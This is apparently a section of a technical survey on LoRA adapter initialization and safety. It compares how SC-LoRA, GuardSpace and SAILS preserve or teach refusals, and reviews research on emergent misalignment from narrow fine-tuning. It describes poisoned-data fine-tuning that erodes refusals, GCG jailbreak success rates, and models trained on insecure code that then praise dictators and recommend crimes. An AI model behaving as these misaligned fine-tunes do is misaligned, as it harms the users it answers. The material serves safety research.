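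### Why SC-LoRA's start seemed to be enough

SC-LoRA, with no constraint, gave harmful answers only 1.2 percent of the time after training on poisoned math data. GuardSpace's start gave them 52.0 percent of the time without its projector. Both experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 128-component starts, but they differed in many other ways. (The GuardSpace figures assume that it used the same training settings as its baselines.)

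| | SC-LoRA experiment | GuardSpace ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the data | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful examples seen, with repeats | 256 | 1,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 1,250 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Basis of the start | outputs that math uses and refusals don't | components that contribute least on harmful prompts |
| Answers counted as harmful | rated 5 out of 5 | flagged as unsafe |
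| Standard LoRA | 1.2% | 56.0% |
| Safe start alone | 1.2% | 52.0% |

The results probably differ mainly because of the training conditions or the scoring, rather than the choice of basis. Luo and colleagues also tested CorDA's knowledge mode, which uses the same formula as GuardSpace's start, and it also gave harmful answers 1.2 percent of the time. Nearly the same start therefore looked safe in their experiment but unsafe in the GuardSpace experiment. The standard LoRA results also differ by almost 55 points, so the GuardSpace experiment was a much harsher test.

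Learning rate accounts for part of this. When Luo and colleagues raised standard LoRA's learning rate to 0.00005, the value used in the GuardSpace experiment, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.2 to 23.6 percent. They didn't test SC-LoRA at that learning rate. Under Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the weights could move about 16 times as far in the GuardSpace experiment, ignoring any learning-rate decay.

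The length of training probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the model gave harmful answers to Qi and colleagues' questions during training. Without the projector, the rate stayed low for the first six or seven passes and then jumped above 20 percent. Six passes are 750 steps, and Luo and colleagues stopped after 200. But Zhang and colleagues don't show the same curve for a standard start, so it is unclear whether the safe start delayed the jump.

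SC-LoRA's start seems to have had some effect of its own. On the poisoned data, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the harmful-answer rate from 10.9 to 1.2 percent, while math accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Most plausibly, a safe start slows the loss of refusals, and Luo and colleagues stopped training before it became visible.

To test this, an experimenter could train from SC-LoRA's start under GuardSpace's conditions, with 10 percent harmful data and 1,250 steps, and measure refusals at regular intervals. The comparison would need a standard start and GuardSpace's start at the same rank, each with and without the projector, and several seeds and learning rates for each. The same judge would have to score every answer. If SC-LoRA's start only slows the damage, its harmful-answer rate should climb later than the standard start's but eventually approach it. If the rate stayed low to the end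 at equal math accuracy, the basis matters, and a well-chosen start could protect refusals without a constraint.

The experimenter should also record the size of Ax′ for harmful prompts during training. According to the algebra, it should grow in the runs without a projector before refusals fail. If refusals failed while Ax′ stayed small, the cause would have to be something other than drift in A.

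## Starts built from interpretable features: SAILS

SAILS builds its start from features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the model. Many of these features have a readable meaning, such as privacy or legal rules, whereas a developer can't tell what any one of the starting directions in SC-LoRA or GuardSpace represents. SAILS is also meant to teach refusals to base models that have had no safety training, rather than to preserve the refusals of chat models.

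### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A single entry in a model's activations usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference when only a few concepts are active at once.

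A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. It takes an activation h and computes

z = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets negative or small entries to zero. Training makes ĥ match h while keeping most entries of z at zero. The result approximates each activation as a short sum,

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

in which zᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ, a column of D, is its decoder direction. Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that SAILS uses for Google's Gemma models, includes SAEs with 16,384 features for activations that have 3,584 entries. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts automatically written descriptions of these features.

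An SAE's features depend partly on its random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75 percent of the others. Most features reappeared almost every time, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features responded mainly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions.

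Individual unstable features rarely matched between runs, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. An initialization built from the span of many features may therefore depend less on the SAE's seed than the description of any single feature does.

### From features to a starting B

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MiLoRA, introduced SAILS in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They run safe and unsafe answers through the model and record each SAE feature's average strength on each set. They then keep the 30 percent of features with the largest absolute difference between the two averages.

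The next step reduces the decoder directions of these features to a small basis. With the directions as the rows of a matrix F, Wang and colleagues compute FᵀF and take its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions that the selected features have most in common. They keep enough eigenvectors to explain 80 percent of the total, or as many as the adapter's rank allows. A QR decomposition then makes the basis orthonormal. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can already be chosen that way, so this step changes at most their signs. The start is

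B0 = 0.1 × U,

where the columns of U are the basis vectors.

For example, suppose the selected features have directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The eigenvalues of FᵀF are 1.8, 1 and 0.2. The first eigenvector, (0.95, 0.32, 0), lies halfway between the two similar features, and the second is the remaining feature, (0, 0, 1). Together they explain 93 percent of the total, so a rank-2 adapter starts with both. A rank-1 adapter starts with only the first and loses the third feature, even if that feature differs most between safe and unsafe answers. This happens because the eigenvectors depend on how the directions overlap, not on the size of the differences.

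SAILS condenses about 4,900 features (30% of 16,384) into 16 directions, so each column of B0 blends many features. This weakens the link between the start and any readable concept. Randomly chosen features might even give much the same directions, which Wang and colleagues could check by building a start from them.

The paper doesn't specify how SAILS sets A, or whether it subtracts the starting product BA from the frozen weights. A probably keeps LoRA's usual random values, since the paper describes a replacement only for B, which LoRA sets to zero. Omitting the subtraction would matter less here than in a chat model, because a base model has little refusal behavior to damage.

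With a random A, the features also have little influence on the first update, most of which is the same as in standard LoRA. In the two-term formula, −η(G AᵀA + BBᵀG), a random A contributes a factor of about 1/3 along its own directions, while B0, which is built from the features, contributes 0.1², or 0.01. The random A therefore has about 33 times as much influence as B0 under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the ratio is closer to five or six.

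It is also unclear which matrices the start applies to. The SAE describes the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. The LoRA baseline has adapters on four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), but only the output matrix writes to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, a decoder direction has 3,584 entries, while the query matrix has 4,096 outputs and the key and value matrices have 2,048 each. U therefore can't be copied directly into the adapters for those three matrices, and the published algorithm has no rule for them.

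The number of adapted layers is uncertain too. For Gemma-2-9B, Wang and colleagues took features from five of the 42 layers. They report 0.19 percent of the parameters as trainable for both SAILS and standard LoRA in their results, but about 0.02 percent for SAILS in their efficiency analysis. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on the same four matrices in every layer of this model, and these adapters made up 0.193 percent of its parameters. The 0.19 percent figure therefore fits adapters in all 42 layers, while 0.02 percent fits adapters in only the five selected layers. If the 0.02 percent figure is right, SAILS and LoRA differed in which layers they trained as well as in how they were initialized.

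### Refusals taught to base models

Wang and colleagues tested SAILS on the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a collection that includes conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers kept the first exchange of 16,475 conversations in which the attempt had failed, using 11,532 for training and 823 to identify features. They added one ordinary instruction from Alpaca for every four safety examples. All adapters had rank 16.

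The language model Kimi K2 rated the answers on the usual five-point scale, where lower is safer. The safe-answer rate is the percentage of answers to held-out HH-RLHF requests rated 1 or 2. The table also gives the average rating on HEx-PHI, the out-of-distribution test, which contains 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The jailbreak rate is the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string that makes the model comply. The safety prompt is an instruction to refuse harmful requests, given to the base model with no further training.

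| Model and measure | Base model | Safety prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | SAILS | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, safe answers | 52.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HEx-PHI | 3.63 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreaks | 32.6% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, safe answers | 57.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
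| Gemma-2-9B, HEx-PHI | 3.95 | 1.26 | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks | 34.0% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | 62.0% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HEx-PHI | 4.09 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | 31.1% | 21.6% | 20.9% | 19.2% | 14.0% | 14.7% |

SAILS did better than LoRA and full fine-tuning on every measure and came close to the official chat models. It also kept general ability at least as well as LoRA. Gemma-2-9B averaged 40.4 percent accuracy on five standard benchmarks with SAILS and 35.0 percent with LoRA.

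On average, SAILS's advantage over LoRA was about the same on unfamiliar requests (HEx-PHI) as on familiar ones (HH-RLHF). On Gemma-2-2B, SAILS lowered the harmfulness score relative to LoRA by 0.38 on HEx-PHI and 0.39 on HH-RLHF. The reduction was larger on HEx-PHI for Gemma-2-9B (0.53 against 0.39) and smaller for Llama (0.24 against 0.37). SAILS seems to have taught refusal more thoroughly overall, but there is no consistent sign that it made refusals spread further beyond the training data.

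The LoRA baseline was also weak. On both Gemma models, the safety prompt alone gave a higher safe-answer rate and a lower HEx-PHI score than standard LoRA trained on more than 11,000 safety examples. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and found 0.00005 best for LoRA, DoRA and SAILS. Lee and colleagues found that standard LoRA did best at 0.0002 or higher, though on other models and tasks. A higher rate or longer training might have closed some of the gap.

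### What else could explain the gain

The experiments don't include a random orthonormal B of the same size, so we can't tell whether the features helped or whether any nonzero B would have done the same. Li, Luo and colleagues found that starting both matrices at random, which makes B nonzero, helps most when the learning rate is low. SAILS fits that description if A is random. In Gemma-2-9B, a typical entry of B0 is about 0.0017, more than 30 times the learning rate. The gain could therefore come from larger updates rather than from safety features.

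The paper also doesn't compare SAILS with PiSSA, a gradient-based start or SC-LoRA. With suitable weights on its two sets of examples, SC-LoRA's formula could find directions that separate safe from unsafe answers without an SAE. Comparing SAILS with SC-LoRA would therefore show whether the SAE adds anything.

Results for different choices of layers suggest considerable noise. On Gemma-2-2B, features from layer 10 alone gave a safe-answer rate of 92.8 percent, and features from layer 20 alone gave 96.2 percent. Using both layers gave 86.6 percent, below standard LoRA's 87.6. Wang and colleagues argue that irrelevant layers add noise to the subspace, which might explain why using all 26 layers gave only 92.4 percent. It doesn't explain why two layers that work well separately do worse together. Chance differences between training runs could explain that, but the paper doesn't report how much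 results vary across seeds.

The main results use the best combination, layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. If Wang and colleagues picked it by its score on the test requests, the 96.8 percent is somewhat too high. Scores vary by 10.2 points across layer choices, which is more than the 9.2-point advantage over LoRA. But SAILS led by at least 7 points on all three models, and seven of the other nine layer choices on Gemma-2-2B beat LoRA by more than 5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

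Some of the published numbers can't be right. The high-risk rate is the percentage of answers rated 5, so no answer can count as both safe and high-risk. But in the December 2025 version's comparison of ranks, the two percentages add up to more than 100 at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 32. At rank 32, 96.8 percent of answers are safe and 6.6 percent are high-risk. The general-ability score for SAILS on Gemma-2-2B is also inconsistent: it is 0.366 in the main table but 0.400 in the text and in an ablation. These errors don't directly affect the largest gaps, but they make small differences in the ablations hard to trust.

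A high safe-answer rate also doesn't guarantee good refusals. Some of the sample refusals in the paper are incoherent, and a meaningless answer to a harmful request is still harmless. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The five general benchmarks use short multiple-choice questions, so they could miss both problems. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous and have someone read a sample of the answers.

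### Training moves away from the features

Wang and colleagues also tried a training penalty that keeps the model close to the chosen subspace. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Start | Penalty | Safe answers | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 87.6% | 1.56 |
| Standard | yes | 90.4% | 1.42 |
| SAILS | no | 96.8% | 1.17 |
| SAILS | yes | 95.2% | 1.24 |

The start alone did slightly better than the start with the penalty. Nearly all the reported rates are multiples of 0.2 percent, which would fit a sample of 500 answers. With samples of that size, a gap of 1.6 points would arise by chance about one time in five. The 9.2-point gap between the two starts would almost never arise by chance, although this calculation leaves out the uncertainty from differences between training runs.

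In GuardSpace, by contrast, a fixed constraint mattered far more than the initialization. The two results are compatible because GuardSpace's constraint has to stop training from undoing refusals, while SAILS trains on refusals, so its training doesn't push the model toward harmful behavior. The SAILS penalty is also crude because it acts on the model's whole activation and penalizes everything outside the subspace, including most of what the model needs to write a sensible answer.

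Without the penalty, training rotated B far from its starting directions. The average angle between the starting and final subspaces was 41 degrees for Gemma-2-2B, 44 for Llama-3.1-8B and 54 for Gemma-2-9B. With the penalty, it was 10 to 13 degrees. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a space this large would be nearly perpendicular, so the final B still kept a substantial part of its starting subspace. The rotation isn't surprising, because B0 is so small that about 33 Adam steps in a consistent direction can move an entry of B by as much as its typical starting value.

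The rotation makes the adapter harder to interpret because the finished adapter writes partly along directions that the descriptions of the starting features don't cover. The version with the penalty stays closer to the described features, and Wang and colleagues recommend it when interpretability matters most.

### Where the error floor comes from

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that SAE features identify the right subspace better than raw activations do. They assume that r concepts differ between safe and unsafe answers, each with its own direction, and that the correct subspace is the span of those r directions. They measure the error of an estimated subspace by

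‖P̂ − P‖,

where P̂ and P are the projections onto the estimated and correct subspaces, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The rival method subtracts the average activation on unsafe answers from the average on safe answers and uses the resulting single direction. This direction lies inside the correct subspace, so P − P̂ is a projection onto the remaining r − 1 directions. Its Frobenius norm is √(r − 1), or about 3.87 at rank 16. Wang and colleagues call this error irreducible and attribute it to activations mixing concepts.

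The error comes from allowing the raw-activation method only one direction. No single direction can span a 16-dimensional subspace, whether it comes from raw activations or an SAE. If the SAE method could keep only one feature, its error would also be at least √(r − 1).

Raw activations can supply more than one direction. Subedi and colleagues point out that methods based on differences between class averages yield at most k − 1 directions for k classes, so two classes give only one. PivotLoRA avoids this limit by using the eight directions in which activations vary most, which it finds without an SAE. One can also compute a separate safe-minus-unsafe difference for each type of harmful request. If the safe and unsafe examples within each type differ only in the r relevant concepts, every difference lies in the correct subspace, and r linearly independent differences recover it exactly.

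The guarantee for the SAE method depends on a strong assumption. It bounds the error by

2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν),

where ν is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true direction of its concept, and σ₀ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of true directions. If the true directions are perpendicular and have length one, σ₀ is 1. At rank 16, the bound is below 3.87 only when ν is less than about 0.165, which means that every decoder direction is within about 9.5 degrees of the truth. The theorem thus assumes that the SAE has already found the concepts almost exactly.

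It is unclear whether real SAEs are that accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees, and on average a quarter of matches failed even that test. They studied GPT-2 rather than the models used for SAILS, and stable features may be more accurate than unstable ones. Still, if two SAEs' directions for the same feature are 45 degrees apart, at least one is more than 20 degrees from the true direction.

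Wang and colleagues present their rank comparison as support for the theorem, since the safe-answer rate rose from 86.2 percent at rank 1 to 96.8 percent at rank 16. But a rank-1 adapter also has one-sixteenth as many trainable parameters, so it may simply have learned less. A fairer test would keep the rank at 16 and vary only how many columns of B start from features.

### Do the features concern safety?

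Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the Neuronpedia descriptions of the selected features. About 35 percent concerned safety, broadly defined to include ethics, privacy and law, compared with less than 5 percent in random samples. These figures are inconsistent if the selection was 30 percent of all features, because at least 10.5 percent of all features would then concern safety, and random samples should show a similar or higher share. The figures could both be right if the 30 percent came from a smaller pool, such as the features active on the sampled answers.

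Strengthening the safety features during generation made the model's answers to harmful prompts less toxic, and suppressing the features made the answers more toxic. This is more direct evidence that the features affect safety behavior, but it doesn't show that the 16 blended directions in B0 do.

The descriptions may be unreliable. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE features could steer a model's behavior about as well as a LoRA baseline, but only after the Neuronpedia labels were replaced with labels from another method. Safety concepts may also be hard for SAEs to capture. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe-SAIL*, a project separate from SAILS, that these concepts are rare in text and that researchers had not yet established when SAEs represent them in detail. An SAE may have few features for concepts that are rare in its training data.

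Ordinary fine-tuning might not use these features at all. Prasanth K trained adapters on Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 Alpaca examples, then trained new SAEs on the difference the adapters made to the model's activations. Each new feature's cosine similarity to its closest Gemma Scope feature averaged only about 0.07. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would also average about 0.07, so the match was no better than chance. The paper instead compares its result with zero, the expected similarity between two random directions.

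That could mean LoRA writes along directions that the original SAE doesn't contain, so a safety audit based on the original features could miss what an adapter has changed. It could also mean that many of the new SAE's features never became active and kept their random starting directions. The study used only one seed, so neither explanation is well supported. Repeating the study on a SAILS adapter would show how much of the final update still follows known features.

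### Other uses of features in 2026

No independent replication of SAILS seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One obstacle was the limited supply of SAEs, which restricted Wang and colleagues to testing models that already had them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, so the method could now be tried on those models.

Other work that year used features at different stages of fine-tuning. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to guide instruction tuning with less data, then trains ordinary rank-16 adapters. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) changes the adapter itself. For each input, TopKLoRA computes Ax, sets negative entries to zero and keeps only the k largest. Each row of A then acts as a condition, and when it holds, the adapter adds the direction in the matching column of B.

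TopKLoRA learns its directions from the task rather than taking them from an SAE. Developers therefore interpret the adapter after training, which avoids the problem of B rotating away from its described start. However, they can't add BA into the frozen weights, because the adapter's effect depends on which conditions each input meets.

None of this work tests whether a feature-based start helps a model keep its existing refusals. Wang and colleagues measured refusals right after training the models to refuse and did not fine-tune them again. SAILS starts the adapter in safety-related directions so that training can change them, but a start meant to protect refusals would probably have to avoid those directions, as SC-LoRA does. The QR step in SAILS already computes directions perpendicular to the safety subspace, so an experimenter could start B from 16 of those, fine-tune a chat model on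 harmless data, and compare its refusals with those from a random B of the same size.

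## Narrow training that turns a model broadly harmful

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also make it give harmful answers to harmless questions about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained aligned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

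Fine-tuning on insecure code is the clearest available test of which behavior a model generalizes, because the training data fit at least two lessons. The model can learn to write insecure code or to act like someone who wishes the user harm. Both lower the training loss, so only testing the model on questions outside the training data can distinguish them. The framing of the data also matters, since most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

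An adapter's initialization might influence how the model generalizes from narrow training. As of early December 2026, no published experiment has been found that varies only the initialization and measures emergent misalignment. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how adapters produce emergent misalignment and which other training choices change it.

### How researchers measure it

In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for or how to make money quickly. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

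Tests for emergent misalignment measure something different from refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong effect. An initialization that protects refusals might therefore do nothing to prevent emergent misalignment.

The measure is also sensitive to superficial features of the data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

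How much misalignment a test finds also depends on the type of question it uses. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and writing summaries. Misalignment spread more strongly to questions that shared the training data's task than to those that shared its topic. A test made up mostly of requests for advice could therefore exaggerate how broadly a model trained on bad advice misbehaves.

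### Nearly the same vector on every input

A rank-1 adapter computes b(a · x), so it can only add multiples of one vector, b, to a layer's output. If a · x is about the same for every input, the adapter adds nearly the same vector each time. It then acts much like a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior.

Adapters of higher rank can act the same way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. The researchers compared the vectors the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line, although the adapter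 could have used 64 independent directions. Steering vectors trained directly, without an adapter, generalized at least as well on three tasks. None of these tasks involved emergent misalignment.

The first-step formula suggests a reason, because training on input x changes the adapter's output on input x′ in proportion to the overlap A0x · A0x′. Suppose the inputs share a large common part, as (3, 1) and (3, −1) do. If A0 passes both entries through unchanged, the overlap is 10 for the training input with itself and 8 with the other input, so the other input gets 80 percent of the same change. If A0 reads only the second entry, the overlaps are 1 and −1, so the other input gets an equal change in the opposite direction. An initialization that ignores the common part of the activations might therefore make an adapter less likely to act as a constant vector, though no published work seems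 to have tried this.

The learned vector also varies between seeds. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector for the same task five times, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). Quite different vectors can therefore produce similar behavior.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism. They told a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it generate number sequences. A student model trained on the numbers with rank-8 adapters picked up the preference. The student had learned a vector closely aligned with the one the instruction added in the teacher, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the effect. The preference did not transfer under full fine-tuning. It also failed to transfer when the adapters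 were trained with plain gradient descent, because a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominated the updates.

### One direction or several

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ed Turner and Anna Soligo looked for a misalignment vector in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, then subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. When they added this vector to the original chat model's activations, up to 50 percent of its answers were misaligned.

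Removing a direction found this way also reduced misalignment in other fine-tunes. Turner and Soligo took one from a medical model with nine rank-1 adapters. They removed it from the activations of a model trained on extreme sports advice with 336 adapters, and that model's misalignment fell from 20.2 to 4.5 percent.

But a single rank-1 adapter also caused emergent misalignment, and its vector b was almost unrelated to the misalignment direction at the same layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so the overlap was slightly above chance.

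Turner and Soligo found support for two explanations. First, b may be mostly irrelevant, with a small harmful component. Removing the misalignment direction from b cut misalignment by 30 percent, while removing it from the model's activations at that layer cut it by 76 percent. Second, later layers may turn different vectors into similar ones. The changes caused by b and by the misalignment direction reached a similarity of 0.42 in those layers. An adapter that starts far from the misalignment direction could therefore cause misalignment without turning toward it.

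Blocking the direction during training gives stronger evidence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same 14B model on identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences in its activations gave a small "persona" subspace before any fine-tuning. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5 percent. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked more than the broad behavior.

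When Nadaf instead stopped the weights from changing along the same subspace, the misalignment rate was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the block. The block lasted throughout training, whereas initialization sets only the starting weights, so initializing B perpendicular to the persona directions probably wouldn't prevent emergent misalignment either. SaLoRA's module, which also blocks only chosen output directions, has a similar weakness.

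The directions that misaligned fine-tunes share in their weight changes may be a better target. Preventing training from changing the weights along these directions lowered the model's relative preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as doing the same for random directions. But the share of answers that the judge rated misaligned fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent.

Misaligned fine-tunes also probably do not all use the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared directions from four harmful datasets in Qwen2.5-32B. After correcting for the uneven spread of activations, they found a similarity of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice, and 0.12 or below for every other pair. Directions from the same dataset but different seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

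Drake and Eberstadt cut a medical model's misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent by removing the model's own direction, but removing the direction derived from insecure code didn't help. This seems to conflict with Turner and Soligo's result, possibly because Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned their medical model, whereas Turner and Soligo used adapters throughout.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

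In their main experiment, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, either with rank-32 LoRA adapters or by updating every weight. Over four seeds, the LoRA models gave 109 misaligned answers out of 3,200 (3.4 percent), and the fully fine-tuned models gave 11 (0.3 percent). The LoRA rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of a control trained on secure code, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 6.3.

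Neither learning rate nor training loss explains the gap. When both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, LoRA produced 3.5 percent misaligned answers and full fine-tuning produced 0.1 percent. Full fine-tuning still produced less than 1 percent when a lower learning rate made its training loss match LoRA's.

Another possible objection is that fully fine-tuned models often answer ordinary questions with code, which this measure doesn't count as misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt checked this on a coding version of the model by asking it to reason in words first. That raised the share of prose answers from 26 percent to about 90 percent, but fewer than 2 percent of the coherent ones were misaligned.

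Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general, however. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for one seed.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training uses an existing harmful persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning can build the separate skill. Bad medical advice is already close to broadly harmful behavior, so training on it produces that behavior with either method.

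The evidence for the shortcut is that pushing the original model's activations toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while pushing them in a random direction gave a slope of about zero. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the effect isn't specific to insecure code.

Variation between seeds is the closest thing to evidence about the effect of initialization. With one of five seeds, LoRA training on insecure code produced only one misaligned answer in 800, the same as its secure-code control. With three of the other seeds, about 5 percent of answers were misaligned. This difference may be due to the random initial values in A or to the order of the training examples, since a seed normally sets both.

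### Rank, loss and the optimizer

Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank when training on insecure code. With one seed per rank, misalignment fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, misalignment instead peaked at a rank of about 50. The paper tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of the model, with three seeds each. The rates were low, around 2 percent, and most of the effect came from two questions.

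The two studies disagree about low ranks, possibly because they trained their adapters to different extents. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no more misalignment than its control. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to rank and amount of training together, because their rank-64 adapters always reached a lower loss than their rank-1 adapters.

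More training on openly harmful data generally makes misalignment worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training subject fell, for example when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice. It also tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none produced better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

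The choice of optimizer can affect how misaligned a fine-tuned model becomes. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney compared four optimizers on four sizes of Qwen3 and four harmful datasets. Misalignment rates differed sevenfold between optimizers. Muon, which spreads each update evenly over many directions, caused the least misalignment, and Lion caused the most. The optimizers still differed at the same training loss, whereas learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only by changing the final loss.

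Adam and Lion concentrated the adapter's change in a few directions. When Jason, Leask and McKinney added a penalty that spread the change more evenly, alignment improved for both optimizers and loss barely rose. With Adam, the penalty eliminated emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Concentration doesn't fully explain the differences in alignment, though. Models trained using Lion with the penalty were still much less aligned than those trained with Muon, and the penalty worsened alignment under plain gradient descent, which concentrated the change most.

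Initialization could act like the learning rate and change only how fast the model learns, in which case its effect on misalignment should disappear when runs are compared at the same loss. The effect could remain if initialization instead acts like the optimizer and changes how the update spreads over directions. PiSSA and orthonormal initializations might well differ in this spread, because PiSSA starts with unequal singular values while orthonormal initializations treat all their directions alike.

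### Steering during training

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to create or prevent misalignment by adding a vector to the activations during full fine-tuning. When they trained the 32B model on insecure code while steering it toward the persona, 0.50 percent of its answers were misaligned over three seeds, the same as without steering. Steering with a random vector gave 0.58 percent.

For models trained on bad medical advice, steering away from the persona raised misalignment from 24.2 to 49.7 percent in the 7B model and from 19.2 to 28.4 percent in the 32B model. Steering with random vectors lowered misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the steering by moving the weights further toward the persona.

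When LoRA adapters were trained on insecure code, removing the persona direction from the activations during training did reduce misalignment, leaving 2.0 percent of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent when a random direction was removed. Blocking a direction can therefore help on one dataset even if pushing against it does harm on another. These results don't transfer directly to initialization, because steering applies the same push throughout training, whereas training can change an adapter's initial values from the first step.

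### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a second adapter to keep unwanted behavior out of the final model. The method has three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a new task adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Remove the inoculation adapter and keep only the task adapter.

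With frozen matrices BI and AI, a layer computes (W0 + BIAI + BA)x during the main training and (W0 + BA)x afterwards. The frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted behavior, so building it into BA would reduce the training loss less.

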